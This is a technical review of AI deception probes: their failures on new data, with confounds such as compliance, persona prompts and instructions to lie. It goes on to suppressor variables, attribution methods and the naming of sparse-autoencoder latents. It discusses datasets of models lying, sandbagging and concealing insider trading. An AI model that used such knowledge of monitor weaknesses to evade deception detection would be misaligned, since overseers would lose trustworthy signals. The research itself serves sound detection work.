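Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, told four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 to write their own answers to 1,000 factual questions, either honestly or falsely, and trained probes on the activations at the last token of each answer. The best probe for each model had an AUC of at least 0.998 on held-out answers, consistent with the scores above 0.96 in earlier work.

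When Kumar told the models to lie, they gave the correct answer anyway in 29% to 41% of cases, which fills one of the empty cells in the table at the start of this section. The probe treated these failed lies like successful ones. On the largest model, it separated honest answers from successful lies with an AUC of 1.000, and from failed lies with an AUC of 0.998. It therefore detects something about being told to lie, not the falsehood of the answer. Kumar says this could be an intention to deceive, but thinks the probe probably only recognises the kind of prompt. A classifier using word frequencies instead of activations did little better than chance, so a surface-text baseline would not have exposed the problem.

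Kumar then asked the models to answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and a poet. The average AUC fell to 0.76 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.49 on the 27-billion-parameter one. Kumar attributes this difference to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the cues the probe had learned. Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the average AUC on the other four to 0.979 and 0.983.

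The results only partly support Kumar's conclusion that the original failure came from narrow training data, because Kumar also chose a new layer for the second experiment on the largest model. At the new layer, a probe trained without any styles already had an AUC of 0.921 on the four unseen styles, compared with an average of about 0.49 at the old layer. Most of the recovery therefore seems to come from the change of layer, and only about 0.06 from the more varied training. Both layers gave nearly perfect scores on plain answers, so those scores couldn't have shown which layer was more robust.

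### Changing the speaker

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested the two probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on replies not meant to deceive. Both probes flagged between 87% and 100% of the replies in some groups, including sarcasm, a game called Wrong Answers Only, and actors reciting false excuses. But both flagged fewer than 36% of the replies when the model's task was to translate or paraphrase a lie, which suggests that they don't simply detect falsehoods. The two probes also don't detect the same thing, since the role-play probe flagged 96% of the replies when the model played a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, and the instructed-pairs probe flagged only 4%.

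The exact percentages depend on the cut-off for calling a reply deceptive. Both probes had low rates when the model played an alien visiting Earth, but in the example Gupta and colleagues give, the alien correctly identifies Russia as the largest country. A low rate on true statements doesn't show that a probe can distinguish an honest mistake from a lie.

Von Klinski and colleagues ran a larger test in September 2026. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models 15 personas who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. For about 1,500 questions, they collected a false answer from each model in character and a true answer from it as an ordinary assistant. They then tested eight earlier probes and a chat version of one of them.

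In the simplest comparison, each answer keeps the prompt that produced it. A probe can then score perfectly by recognising the persona prompt. To prevent this, the researchers also placed both answers after the persona prompt. They added three tests in which truth goes against a suspected correlate:

- Likelihood: earlier examples in the conversation reward wrong answers, so the model finds a wrong answer more probable than the right one.
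- Persona belief: the prompt says, for example, that Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", which is correct, and "[11]", which follows the instruction.

These are AUCs for true answers on Llama 3.3 70B, so a score near 0 means that the probe ranks false answers as more truthful:

| What the probe learned from | Own prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
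|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts in chat form | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Simple facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

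The instructed-pairs probe fell from 0.862 to below chance once the prompt no longer revealed the answer. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on compliance, and the exception ranked answers the wrong way round on two of the other four tests. A probe trained on ordinary conversations can easily confuse truth with compliance, because a well-behaved assistant usually both tells the truth and follows instructions.

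The last row shows results for a new probe from von Klinski and colleagues. Its training data include questions that the model is told to answer wrongly, each with both a right and a wrong answer. For these questions, the wrong answer is the compliant and more likely one, so neither compliance nor likelihood can serve as a proxy for truth. As the researchers say, this makes the perfect scores on the three correlate tests unsurprising. The score of 0.976 on personas is more informative, because no personas appear in the training data. The probe's AUC stayed above 0.9 in both persona tests on all three models.

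### Why a probe fails on new data

These failures have at least three possible explanations. The training data may be too narrow, so the probe learns a correlate even though a better feature is available. Different kinds of deception may have different representations, in which case no single probe would find them all. Or "deception" may not name a single property of a language model.

The new probe is good evidence for the first explanation, at least for lies about simple facts, because it is as simple as the older ones and differs mainly in its data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B. Their probe, trained on role-play, had an AUC of 0.71 on reports that conceal insider trading and 0.61 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). They then restricted the probe to a few of the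 100 directions in which the role-play activations varied most. With the right 13 or 14 directions, probes trained on the same role-play examples reached 0.93 on the insider trading reports and 0.83 on sandbagging. The directions that transferred were not the ones the original probe relied on most.

Finding those directions required labelled examples from the new datasets, and the search could also have picked up correlates in those datasets. When a language model chose directions by reading the role-play examples at either extreme of each direction, the AUC rose to 0.88 for insider trading but only to 0.66 for sandbagging. The role-play data evidently contain useful information that ordinary training misses, but that information can be hard to find without examples from the new datasets.

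Low scores between datasets are the main evidence for several kinds of deception. On the largest Gemma 3 model, Kumar's probe for instructed lies had an AUC of 0.46 on role-play and 0.15 on MASK, a set of cases in which a model contradicts what it appears to believe. Kumar argues that this isn't due to using the wrong layer, because retraining at the layer best suited to the new data didn't help on average. (The averages for this check don't match the table of individual scores, so it deserves some caution.)

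Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested seven types of probe on another model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. An ordinary linear probe scored 0.84 when the model tried to convince someone of a false claim about itself, such as that it was human, but only 0.13 when the model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous. A new probe trained on half of the denials scored 0.95 on the rest, so the information needed to predict the label was available. But that label depends on whether the model denies knowing the answer, so the new probe could score well just by recognising denials.

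Narrow data and the existence of several kinds of deception would both lead to poor transfer, so poor transfer alone can't show which explanation is right. If the probe's score were unrelated to the new kind of lie, its AUC would be about 0.5. An AUC of 0.13 is far below that, which means the probe tracks something that goes with lying in one dataset and with honesty in the other, as a correlate of lying would.

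A more useful test is whether a probe trained on one kind of deception works on another when both are as realistic as possible. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B told on instruction with lies it told because the scenario gave it a reason to. Probes trained on spontaneous deception classified instructed deception with 98% accuracy (averaged over the two classes). The best probe trained on instructed deception reached 89% on spontaneous deception, close to the 93% of a probe trained on spontaneous deception. The two probthe directions had a cosine of about 0.5, compared with about 0.01 expected for random directions, which suggests that the two kinds of deception overlap only partly. When the task was to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty, a probe trained on instructed examples recognised only 16% of spontaneous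 fabrications and 39% of omissions.

A detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) had an overall AUC of 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter model, but its two versions scored only 0.72 and 0.53 on the 4% of deceptive replies that followed no instruction to deceive.

The case for the third explanation depends more on how lying is defined than on scores, and no experiment can decide which definition is right. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model would say as an ordinary assistant, because a user who reads a false claim is exposed to it whatever the model's reason for making it. But one could also say that a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is round. On that definition, every label in the same-prompt test flips, and the AUC of the "Did you lie?" probe changes from 0.328 to 0.672.

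Even so, the new probe's results are evidence that there is something to find. A linear probe can apparently detect, in many contexts, agreement with what the assistant would normally say about well-known facts, which is a fairly precise property. For concealment, omission and planned deception, I don't think current evidence settles whether the problem is narrow data or several distinct properties.

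### What the checks can miss

The most common check is to test whether a probe transfers to a dataset built in a different way. This exposes correlates specific to the first dataset, but not those that both datasets share. If two teams collect lies by telling a model to lie, a probe that detects the instruction rather than the lie will transfer between their datasets. A failed transfer is also hard to interpret, as the Gemma and Mistral results show.

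Matched pairs address this by holding everything constant except the property. The same-prompt test holds the prompt constant, and it exposed a problem that the ordinary test had hidden. But researchers can only match what they think of. One earlier probe in the table was trained on a very large set of true and false replies to identical prompts. The persona prompt barely affected it, yet it scored 0.032 on compliance. In its training data, the honest reply repeats information from the prompt and the dishonest one contradicts it, so honesty and agreement with the prompt still go together. Instructed pairs are also matched, but they differ in the instruction and contain no lies to detect.

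Removing a suspected correlate is the third check. In its simplest form, the researcher fits a line that predicts the probe's score s from the correlate c, subtracts the prediction, and computes the AUC of what is left:

s − (α + βc).

Kumar used a test of this kind for entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. Removing entropy lowered the AUC by no more than 0.004 in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, so this kind of uncertainty doesn't explain the high scores. The probability of a particular answer is a related quantity that may still matter, since the instructed-pairs probe failed the likelihood test for it in the table.

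Removal works only for correlates that researchers can name and measure, and a straight-line fit may leave part of the relation in place. It can also remove part of what the probe should detect, for example if lying itself makes a model less certain and researchers subtract uncertainty. Von Klinski and colleagues reverse the correlate instead, which avoids removing too much but still requires them to name it. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt. They take this as a sign of other correlates they have not identified.

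All three checks also need correct labels, and real deception is hard to label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain that calling a false statement strategic requires knowing what the model would have said in other situations. A stick insect, for example, causes false beliefs in birds without planning to. A prompt may also change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may be sincere. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, raise a similar worry that models researchers have trained to lie for tests may not hold the beliefs they are meant to be lying about. They also report wrong labels in a group of scenarios where the model is under pressure to help with something harmful. The false denials that Moustafa and colleagues studied come from that type of setting.

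Researchers often have another language model do the labelling. Luikham checked 120 such labels by hand and agreed with 85% of those for fabrication and 82% of those for omission. There can be other problems even when agreement is high. Gupta and colleagues examined DeceptionBench, whose developers report 97.1% agreement with human judges. They found that in 27 of its 150 scenarios, at least one version of the prompt left out the fact the model was supposed to hide, so the model couldn't have known that its answer was deceptive.

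Wrong labels make a score less informative, even for a good probe. If 15% of the labels in each class are wrong at random, a perfect deception detector has an AUC of only 0.85. A probe that has learned to predict the labelling model's mistakes can score higher.

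## Features that improve prediction without being related to the property

A suppressor is a feature that improves prediction by helping to cancel noise in another feature, even though it has no association with the label. It differs from a correlate, such as the instruction to lie, which is associated with the label, at least in the training data.

Suppose a disease is equally common at every age and raises blood pressure, which also rises with age. A patient's age alone then doesn't help with diagnosis. But a doctor who also knows the patient's blood pressure can compare it with the usual value for that age, and so diagnose more accurately than from blood pressure alone. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a similar example and say that such features, called suppressors, are common in real data. In image classification, for instance, the lighting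 may be unrelated to the label but still help a model adjust for its effect on an object's brightness.

### A worked example

Let the label z be +1 or −1, equally often. Let n be normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, unrelated to z. There are two features:

x₁ = z + n, x₂ = n.

| What the classifier uses | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 69% | 0.76 |
| x₂ | 50% | 0.50 |
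| x₁ − x₂ | 100% | 1.00 |

If x₁ is 0.5, the label could be +1 with noise of −0.5, or −1 with noise of 1.5. We can tell which from the value of x₂, even though x₂ has the same distribution for both labels.

Scoring features one at a time discards x₂, because its average is the same in both classes and its AUC is 0.5. A greedy search picks x₁ first and then adds x₂, because using the two together raises accuracy from 69% to 100%. L1-penalised regression, which also scores features together, keeps both unless the penalty is large.

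The checks for chance don't remove x₂ either, because x₂ really does improve prediction. The 100% accuracy holds on new data of the same kind, and both stability selection and knockoffs would tend to keep x₂.

The classifier's weights, 1 and −1, are equal in size even though only x₁ is related to the property, so a reader could wrongly conclude that both features measure it equally well. Putting the two features on the same scale hardly helps, because the weights become 2.24 and −2. On a common scale, a pure suppressor's weight is always smaller in size than the other feature's, but it can come very close. On the original scales it can be larger. For example, recording x₂ in units twice as big would double its weight to −2.

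The gain from a suppressor also depends on the two features sharing the same noise. Suppose x₂ comes from a second sensor, and on new data the two sensors pick up separate noise of the same size. Subtracting x₂ then adds noise, and accuracy falls to 64%, below the 69% with x₁ alone.

### A suppressor added on purpose

The MMPI's K scale deliberately uses this idea. A defensive patient admits to fewer symptoms, so the score on a clinical scale is roughly the disorder minus the defensiveness. Meehl and Hathaway introduced K in 1946 to measure defensiveness so that psychologists could correct for it. The standard correction adds half of K to the hypochondriasis score, for example, and all of it to the schizophrenia score. A patient with 10 points for hypochondriasis and a K of 16 gets a corrected score of 18.

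K would work like x₂ if it measured only defensiveness. But if people also score high on K because they are well, the correction raises the scores of healthy people and hides part of the difference it is supposed to reveal. This may be one reason why the correction doesn't improve validity, a failure the test's publisher now acknowledges.

### Weights and patterns

Neuroscientists often train a classifier to tell from brain recordings what a person is doing or seeing, then use its weights to locate the relevant brain activity. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that a feature can get a large weight even if it is unrelated to what the classifier predicts. In one of their examples, two classes differ only in the first of two features, but the noise in the two features is correlated. The best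 linear classifier gives the second feature twice the weight of the first. Using both features instead of the first alone raises the correlation with the label from 0.83 to 0.92.

An informative feature can also get a small weight, such as when another feature contains the same signal with less noise. In an example like this, two nonzero weights show only that at least one of the features contains the signal.

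Weights describe how to extract a signal from the features. To find where the signal appears, Haufe and colleagues compute what they call an activation pattern. Let x be the list of features, w the list of weights, and ŝ the extracted signal, which is the weighted sum of the features. With all averages set to zero, write the features as

x = aŝ + ε,

where a is the pattern and ε is whatever the signal doesn't account for. If ε is uncorrelated with ŝ, the covariance of x with ŝ must equal a times the variance of ŝ. Therefore

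a = Cov(x, ŝ) / Var(ŝ) = Σw / Var(ŝ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. In the worked example, x₁ has variance 5, x₂ has variance 4, and their covariance is 4. With weights (1, −1),

Σw = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0).

The extracted signal is z itself, with variance 1, so the pattern is (1, 0). The signal appears in x₁ and not in x₂.

For several signals, the formula becomes A = ΣWΣ_ŝ⁻¹, where each column of W holds the weights for one signal and Σ_ŝ is the covariance matrix of the extracted signals. The formula requires that no extracted signal be a linear combination of the others. The weights could be interpreted directly if the features were uncorrelated and had equal variance, but features in brain recordings are almost always correlated.

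Brain researchers now use the formula routinely. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, for example, applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity and interprets only the size of each entry in the pattern, because the sign can depend on arbitrary choices such as which class counts as positive.

Two of Antverg and Belinkov's neuron rankings also differ in whether they use weights or patterns. The linear ranking uses weights, so it can put a suppressor near the top. Probeless uses the difference in means, which is proportional to the pattern of a linear discriminant analysis classifier. Neither the weights nor the pattern shows what would happen if someone changed the neurons.

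A pattern describes the signal that the classifier extracts, which may not be the intended one. If a deception probe detects the instruction to lie, its pattern shows where that instruction appears in the representation. If the classifier is poor, even a suppressor can have a large entry in the pattern. For example, a classifier that uses x₁ and ignores x₂ has the pattern (1, 0.8), because its output still contains the noise n, which is also in x₂. Computing the pattern from the true label instead of the classifier's output gives (1, 0) again, but the result describes the data rather than the classifier. It also scores each feature separately, which is how x₂ came to be discarded at the start.

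The formula requires a single list of weights that applies to every input. A nonlinear model has no such list, because a feature's effect can change from one input to the next. Covariance also does not detect some nonlinear relations. For example, Guyon and Elisseeff describe two yes-or-no features that predict the label only when used together, and each has zero covariance with the label.

### Tests of attribution methods

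Feature-attribution methods score how important each input feature is to a model's predictions. LIME makes small changes to an input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP divides a prediction among the features by averaging the effect of adding each one to different sets of the others. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across the examples and measures how much accuracy falls.

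All three methods assign importance to the suppressor in the worked example. LIME recovers the weights, 1 and −1. For an input with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, the standard version of SHAP assigns contributions of 3 and −2, which add up to the output of 1. Shuffling x₁ lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, and shuffling x₂ lowers it to 64%.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tested methods that score the importance of each pixel, using artificial images of 8 by 8 pixels. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distracting pattern unrelated to the label appeared in the upper left and upper right. All the pixels also had correlated noise. The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. The classifiers were nearly perfect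 when the signal was strongest. For each method, the researchers computed an AUC, the probability that the method gave a pixel containing the signal more importance than one without it.

LIME and two permutation methods levelled off at an AUC of about 0.6, only slightly better than guessing. SHAP did moderately well, and the activation pattern was close to perfect at the strongest signal. In one dataset the researchers examined closely, the permutation methods gave more importance to the upper right corner, which contained no signal, than to the lower left, which contained only signal and noise. The permutation methods assigned importance to few pixels, which lowers AUC, but the ranking of the methods was similar on a measure that mostly ignores missed pixels.

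*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results from a mathematical analysis of how a range of methods assign importance to two features with correlated noise. LIME, SHAP, permutation importance and several others gave the suppressor nonzero importance. The activation pattern and a few others gave it exactly zero, which the researchers attribute to their use of the correlations in the data. But using correlations isn't sufficient, because a version of SHAP that accounts for them also gave the suppressor nonzero importance. The analysis covers only linear classifiers, and the researchers note that real suppressors may have a slight association with the label.

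### Extending the pattern to nonlinear models

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, adapted the pattern to nonlinear models with a method called PatternLocal:

1. Use LIME or a similar method to find the weights w of a linear model that imitates the classifier near one input.
2. Apply those weights to real training examples, giving more influence to examples close to that input.
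3. Compute the covariance of each feature with the resulting output, and divide by the output's variance plus a small constant that keeps the estimate stable.

One example has two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and independent noise d. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the label is positive when s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best classifier multiplies (x₁ − x₃) by (x₂ + x₃), which removes the noise from both signals. Near any input, this product is approximately a weighted sum of the features, with weights that satisfy w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0, so x₃ has a nonzero weight unless w₁ = w₂. But the covariance of x₃ with the weighted sum is the variance of d times (w₁ − w₂ + w₃), which is zero.

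This derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, while the method uses those of a neighbourhood. In a very small neighbourhood, the weighting by distance makes all the features vary by about the same amount and almost independently, so the pattern is close to the weights and x₃ is again given importance. In the researchers' simulation, x₃ received almost no importance, so the method can work when the neighbourhood is wide enough.

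The researchers also tested PatternLocal on 64-by-64-pixel images containing simple block shapes. On the nonlinear tasks, it generally located the shapes better than other attribution methods did. In a separate test, they kept the signal strength constant and made the noise more correlated, which creates stronger suppressors. Every other method got worse, but PatternLocal remained stable. This is the best evidence that it works as designed.

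Its advantage was less consistent elsewhere. When the shapes could move and rotate and the noise was correlated, simple edge-detection filters did as well or better, although they don't use the classifier at all. On brain scans with artificial lesions, the researchers measured how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions, as a share of the largest distance in the image:

| Method | All regions | Only regions with importance above 0.9 |
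|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 |
| Edge filter (Laplace) | 0.131 | 0.185 |

Lower scores are better, so PatternLocal scored best only after the researchers discarded the less important regions. Even then, on average, 83% of its remaining importance was outside the lesions. The average for integrated gradients, a method based on how the output responds to gradual changes in the input, was 54%, though this varied greatly between images. The researchers also tuned the methods' settings using images in which they knew the correct regions, which someone explaining a real model usually can't do. PatternLocal also needs training data similar to each input, and images that line up with one another, as medical scans often do but everyday photographs don't.

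### What "important" should mean

Whether it is a mistake for LIME and SHAP to assign importance to x₂ depends on what "important" means. In their 2026 paper, Haufe and colleagues argue that a feature should count as important only if it is associated with the label. They point out that people use these methods to check a model against expert knowledge, make discoveries, and decide what to change in the world. A doctor who learns that age was important to a diagnosis may conclude that the disease is related to age, which would be false in the blood pressure example.

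Another view is that a feature is important if the predictor relies on it. An engineer needs this meaning to find out which sensors a system can do without. Disconnecting x₂ lowers accuracy from 100% to 69%, even after retraining, so a method that gave x₂ zero importance would mislead the engineer. The same paper accepts that developers may want to know which features a model uses, for example to remove the others, and that one explanation can't serve every purpose.

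For the classifier x₁ − x₂, the possible meanings lead to different answers:

| Question | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Does the feature help to predict the label on its own? | Yes | No |
| Does prediction get worse without it? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the output tend to change with it in ordinary data? | Yes | No |

The last two questions show that "relies on" is ambiguous. Haufe and colleagues say of a nearly identical example that changing the suppressor would not affect the model's output. That is true if the change also affects the other feature. When a patient grows older, blood pressure rises too, and a model that corrects for age gives the same output as before. But if a clerk types in the wrong age, the output changes. The distinction matters when a regulator finds that a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex. The weight alone doesn't show whether the model is favouring one sex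 or removing an irrelevant effect of sex from another measurement.

Defining importance by association also fails to account for features that are predictive only in combination. In the PatternLocal illustration, x₁, x₂ and the suppressor x₃ are each unrelated to the label on their own, so all three would be unimportant under a strict one-feature test. But x₃ differs from the other two because x₁ and x₂ together help to predict the label without it, while neither pair that includes x₃ predicts the label at all.

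Before naming a selected feature after the label, a researcher needs to know whether the feature is associated with the label, alone or in combination with other features, because a predictor can rely on a feature that isn't. Computing the feature's AUC by itself is a quick first check. A latent with a large weight in a probe but an AUC near 0.5 on its own may be a suppressor or part of a combination, and its weight doesn't justify naming it after the label.

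## Describing a selected feature and testing the description

A latent may predict the label well on its own and still get the wrong name. Researchers usually name latents like this:

1. Run the model on a large collection of texts and record how active the latent is on each token.
2. Collect the passages where it is most active.
3. Ask a person or a language model what those passages have in common, and attach the answer to the latent.

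With 131,000 latents to describe, researchers usually use a language model for the third step. Many look up descriptions of this kind on the website Neuronpedia instead of making their own.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) also proposed a way to score such descriptions. A language model uses only the description to predict how active the unit will be on each token of a passage, and the score measures how closely the predictions follow the real activity. A high score means that the description fits the passages tested, but not that training has found a meaningful latent, since SAEs with frozen random parts score nearly as well as ordinary ones on a similar measure.

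### Starting from the name

Researchers can also start with a concept and look for latents that match it. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, does this for 20 kinds of object, such as birds and horses, in a model that generates images:

1. Generate images of the object in different settings, and use a second model to mark which patches of each image show it.
2. Rank the latents by the share of total activity they account for on the object's patches, minus their share on patches that show other objects.
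3. Train a classifier on all the latents to distinguish the object's patches from the rest of the same images, and measure its accuracy on held-out images.
4. Keep the smallest number of top-ranked latents, up to 64, whose own classifier reaches 95% of that accuracy.

Choosing the latents takes about 28 trillion operations per concept, compared with 250,000 trillion for an older method that generates and scores images for every setting it tries. Comparing patches within the same image is a good precaution because the patches share the same prompt and style.

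However, the 95% rule can be too easy to satisfy. Suppose birds cover 8% of the patches and the full classifier is 96% accurate, so the target is 91.2%. A classifier that always answers "not a bird" is 92% accurate, so a single latent would meet the target even if it had nothing to do with birds. The selected latents are also labeled "birds" without anyone checking what else activates them. Baker therefore treats accuracy as a rough guide and judges the latents by whether they can remove the object from an image or add it.

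In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) want to find traits that nobody has named yet. To compare two subspecies of butterfly, they score each latent by |2 × AUC − 1|, which is 0 when the latent does no better than chance and 1 when it separates the subspecies perfectly in either direction. A biologist can then look at the images and regions where the top latents are most active. They tried this on *Heliconius* butterflies, whose distinguishing marks biologists already know, and the top latents included ones for those marks. This kind of check is convincing, but it is only possible when the distinguishing traits are already known.

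### Latents against plain probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues, who found the full-stop latent, wanted to know whether latents make better predictors than the representations they come from. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether an athlete plays basketball. If latents correspond to concepts, they should help most when data are scarce or messy, because the classifier can use a few sensible quantities instead of thousands of numbers.

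For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents with the largest difference in means at the last token and trained an L1-penalised classifier on them. They trained the competing probes directly on the model's representation, using five standard methods ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks. To make the comparison fair, they imagined a researcher who tries every method, picks the one with the highest AUC on validation data, and reports its AUC on test data. They measured whether this researcher does better when SAE probes are among the options.

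With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the highest validation AUC on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. Adding them also gave no average improvement with as few as two training examples, or when one class made up only 5% of the data.

Two other conditions made the validation data a poor guide, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. In one, they flipped up to half of the training labels at random. In the other, they tested on a different kind of data, such as translated sentences. Logistic regression did better on average in both.

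When SAE probes used only the last token, they beat the plain last-token probes on 2.2% of 60 tasks. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used each latent's highest activity anywhere in the text, but the plain probes were still limited to the last token. Once the plain probes could also combine information from all the tokens, the SAE probes won on only 8.7%.

These results concern prediction. Latents could still be useful because people can read their descriptions, which plain probes don't have.

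### Three latents and what they were called

Kantamneni and colleagues therefore had a language model describe the best single latent for each task. Some descriptions fitted. The best latent for whether a historical figure was male, for example, had the description "references to female individuals", so it predicted the label by being inactive for men. These three cases are less simple:

| Task | AUC | Automatic description |
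|---|---|---|
| Headline from the Obama administration | 0.782 | "strings of numbers, often with mathematical notations" |
| Country is Italy | 0.989 | "names of researchers and scientific authors" |
| Sentence contains "living room" | 0.99 | "mentions of living rooms" |

In the first two cases, the description has no obvious connection with the label. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the headline latent tracks a spurious correlate, while the Italy latent responds to Italian things and is wrongly described. So they trusted the description in one case and the score in the other. They are probably right about Italy, given the high score. But a score of 0.989 alone doesn't establish what the latent responds to, because a latent for Italian surnames might do about as well. The headline latent could also be wrongly described, and checking which headlines activate it would help settle whether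 it is.

The living-room latent has a sensible description, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations. To find out why, the researchers tried the phrase "living room" in 15 other languages. The latent was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and it wasn't active on the French one at all. The description was accurate for English text but left out that the latent depends on the language.

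Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether they could use descriptions to repair a probe. They chose three tasks on which SAE probes did badly after a change in the data, and for each task they took the eight latents with the largest difference in means. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the latents, and OpenAI's o1 ranked them by relevance, with instructions to rank latents low if they seemed spurious given the change. For the living-room task, o1 ranked "mentions of living rooms" first and "objects and materials related to scientific experiments" last. The researchers then removed latents from the bottom of the ranking.

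Keeping only the top latent raised the AUC on the changed data by 0.024 for the living-room task and by 0.052 for a task about whether a sentence answers a question. The paper also reports a gain of 0.077 for a third task, recognising politicians, but it concludes that this task needs all eight latents, which makes sense only if the AUC fell. The two clear gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the change in the data. On the French sentences, the top latent alone had an AUC of 0.64, so all eight together had reached about 0.62. Removing irrelevant latents couldn't help much because the relevant one didn't respond to French.

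When a latent and a label disagree, the label may be wrong. One latent, from an SAE with about a million latents, is active on ungrammatical text. It had an AUC of 0.76 on a well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Many sentences that were labelled grammatical but activated the latent did look ungrammatical. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority verdict contradicted 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the single latent was right more often than a probe on 128 latents, which was right more often than logistic regression.

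That ranking is weaker evidence for the latent than it seems. When a yes-or-no label is wrong, any predictor that disagrees with it is right, so a predictor that has learned the labels less well has an advantage on those sentences. The three were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have lost on the others roughly what it gained on the mislabelled ones. Logistic regression could also find mislabelled sentences.

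### Why descriptions go wrong

A latent's top-activating passages depend on which texts the researcher searches. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues warned in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that a neuron's top examples from one dataset can suggest a single clear concept, while its top examples from another suggest a different one. This could explain the Italy latent. If the collection contains many scientific papers, a latent for Italian things may respond most strongly to Italian authors, and a language model that reads only those passages might well call it a latent for researchers' names.

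Top examples also show nothing about the cases a latent misses. In one experiment, Beattie and colleagues compared SAE latents with k-means, a much older method that sorts data into clusters, on photographs labeled with objects such as people and toilets. They measured purity, the share of a feature's 16 strongest responses that belong to the same kind of object, and average precision, which is high only if a feature ranks most instances of an object above everything else.

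| | Purity | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.795 | 0.031 |
| SAE | 0.748 | 0.224 |

Someone who looked only at the top 16 examples would prefer k-means to the SAE, although the best k-means cluster for "person" was active on roads. The SAE's average precision is far higher, but at 0.224 it is still low, so even the best latent for an object typically misses many instances or responds to other things.

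A latent can miss instances of a concept because the SAE has split the concept across several latents. A small SAE might have one latent for punctuation, while a larger one has separate latents for commas, full stops and brackets. Each of these may have an accurate description, but none covers all punctuation. The living-room latent may be a similar case, if other latents respond to the same idea in other languages.

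Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found evidence of splitting in SAEs trained on image models. They compared latents with attributes that people had recorded in photographs, such as the shape of a bird's bill. Each latent counts as on or off for an image, and the measure of agreement is

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of images activating the latent that have the attribute, and R is the share of images with the attribute that activate the latent. Suppose 100 images show a horse, and a latent is on for 50 of them and for no other images. Then P is 1, R is 0.5, and F₁ is 0.67. If a second latent is on for 40 of the remaining horses and nothing else, the two together have an F₁ of 0.95.

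Klotz and colleagues built such groups one latent at a time, choosing each new latent based on the images the earlier ones had missed. Groups of up to three matched the attributes better than single latents did, for all four types of SAE they tested. The procedure adds a latent only if F₁ improves, so a group can hardly do worse than a single latent, but the groups' advantage remained after the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained SAE matched in the same way. When they allowed up to 20 latents per attribute, half of the 312 bird attributes used five or fewer.

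Their method doesn't cover every kind of splitting. In their example, an SAE might represent a striped belly with one latent for stripes and another for bellies. Recognising a striped belly requires both latents to be on at once, but the method counts a group as on when any of its latents is on, so this pair would also respond to striped wings and plain bellies.

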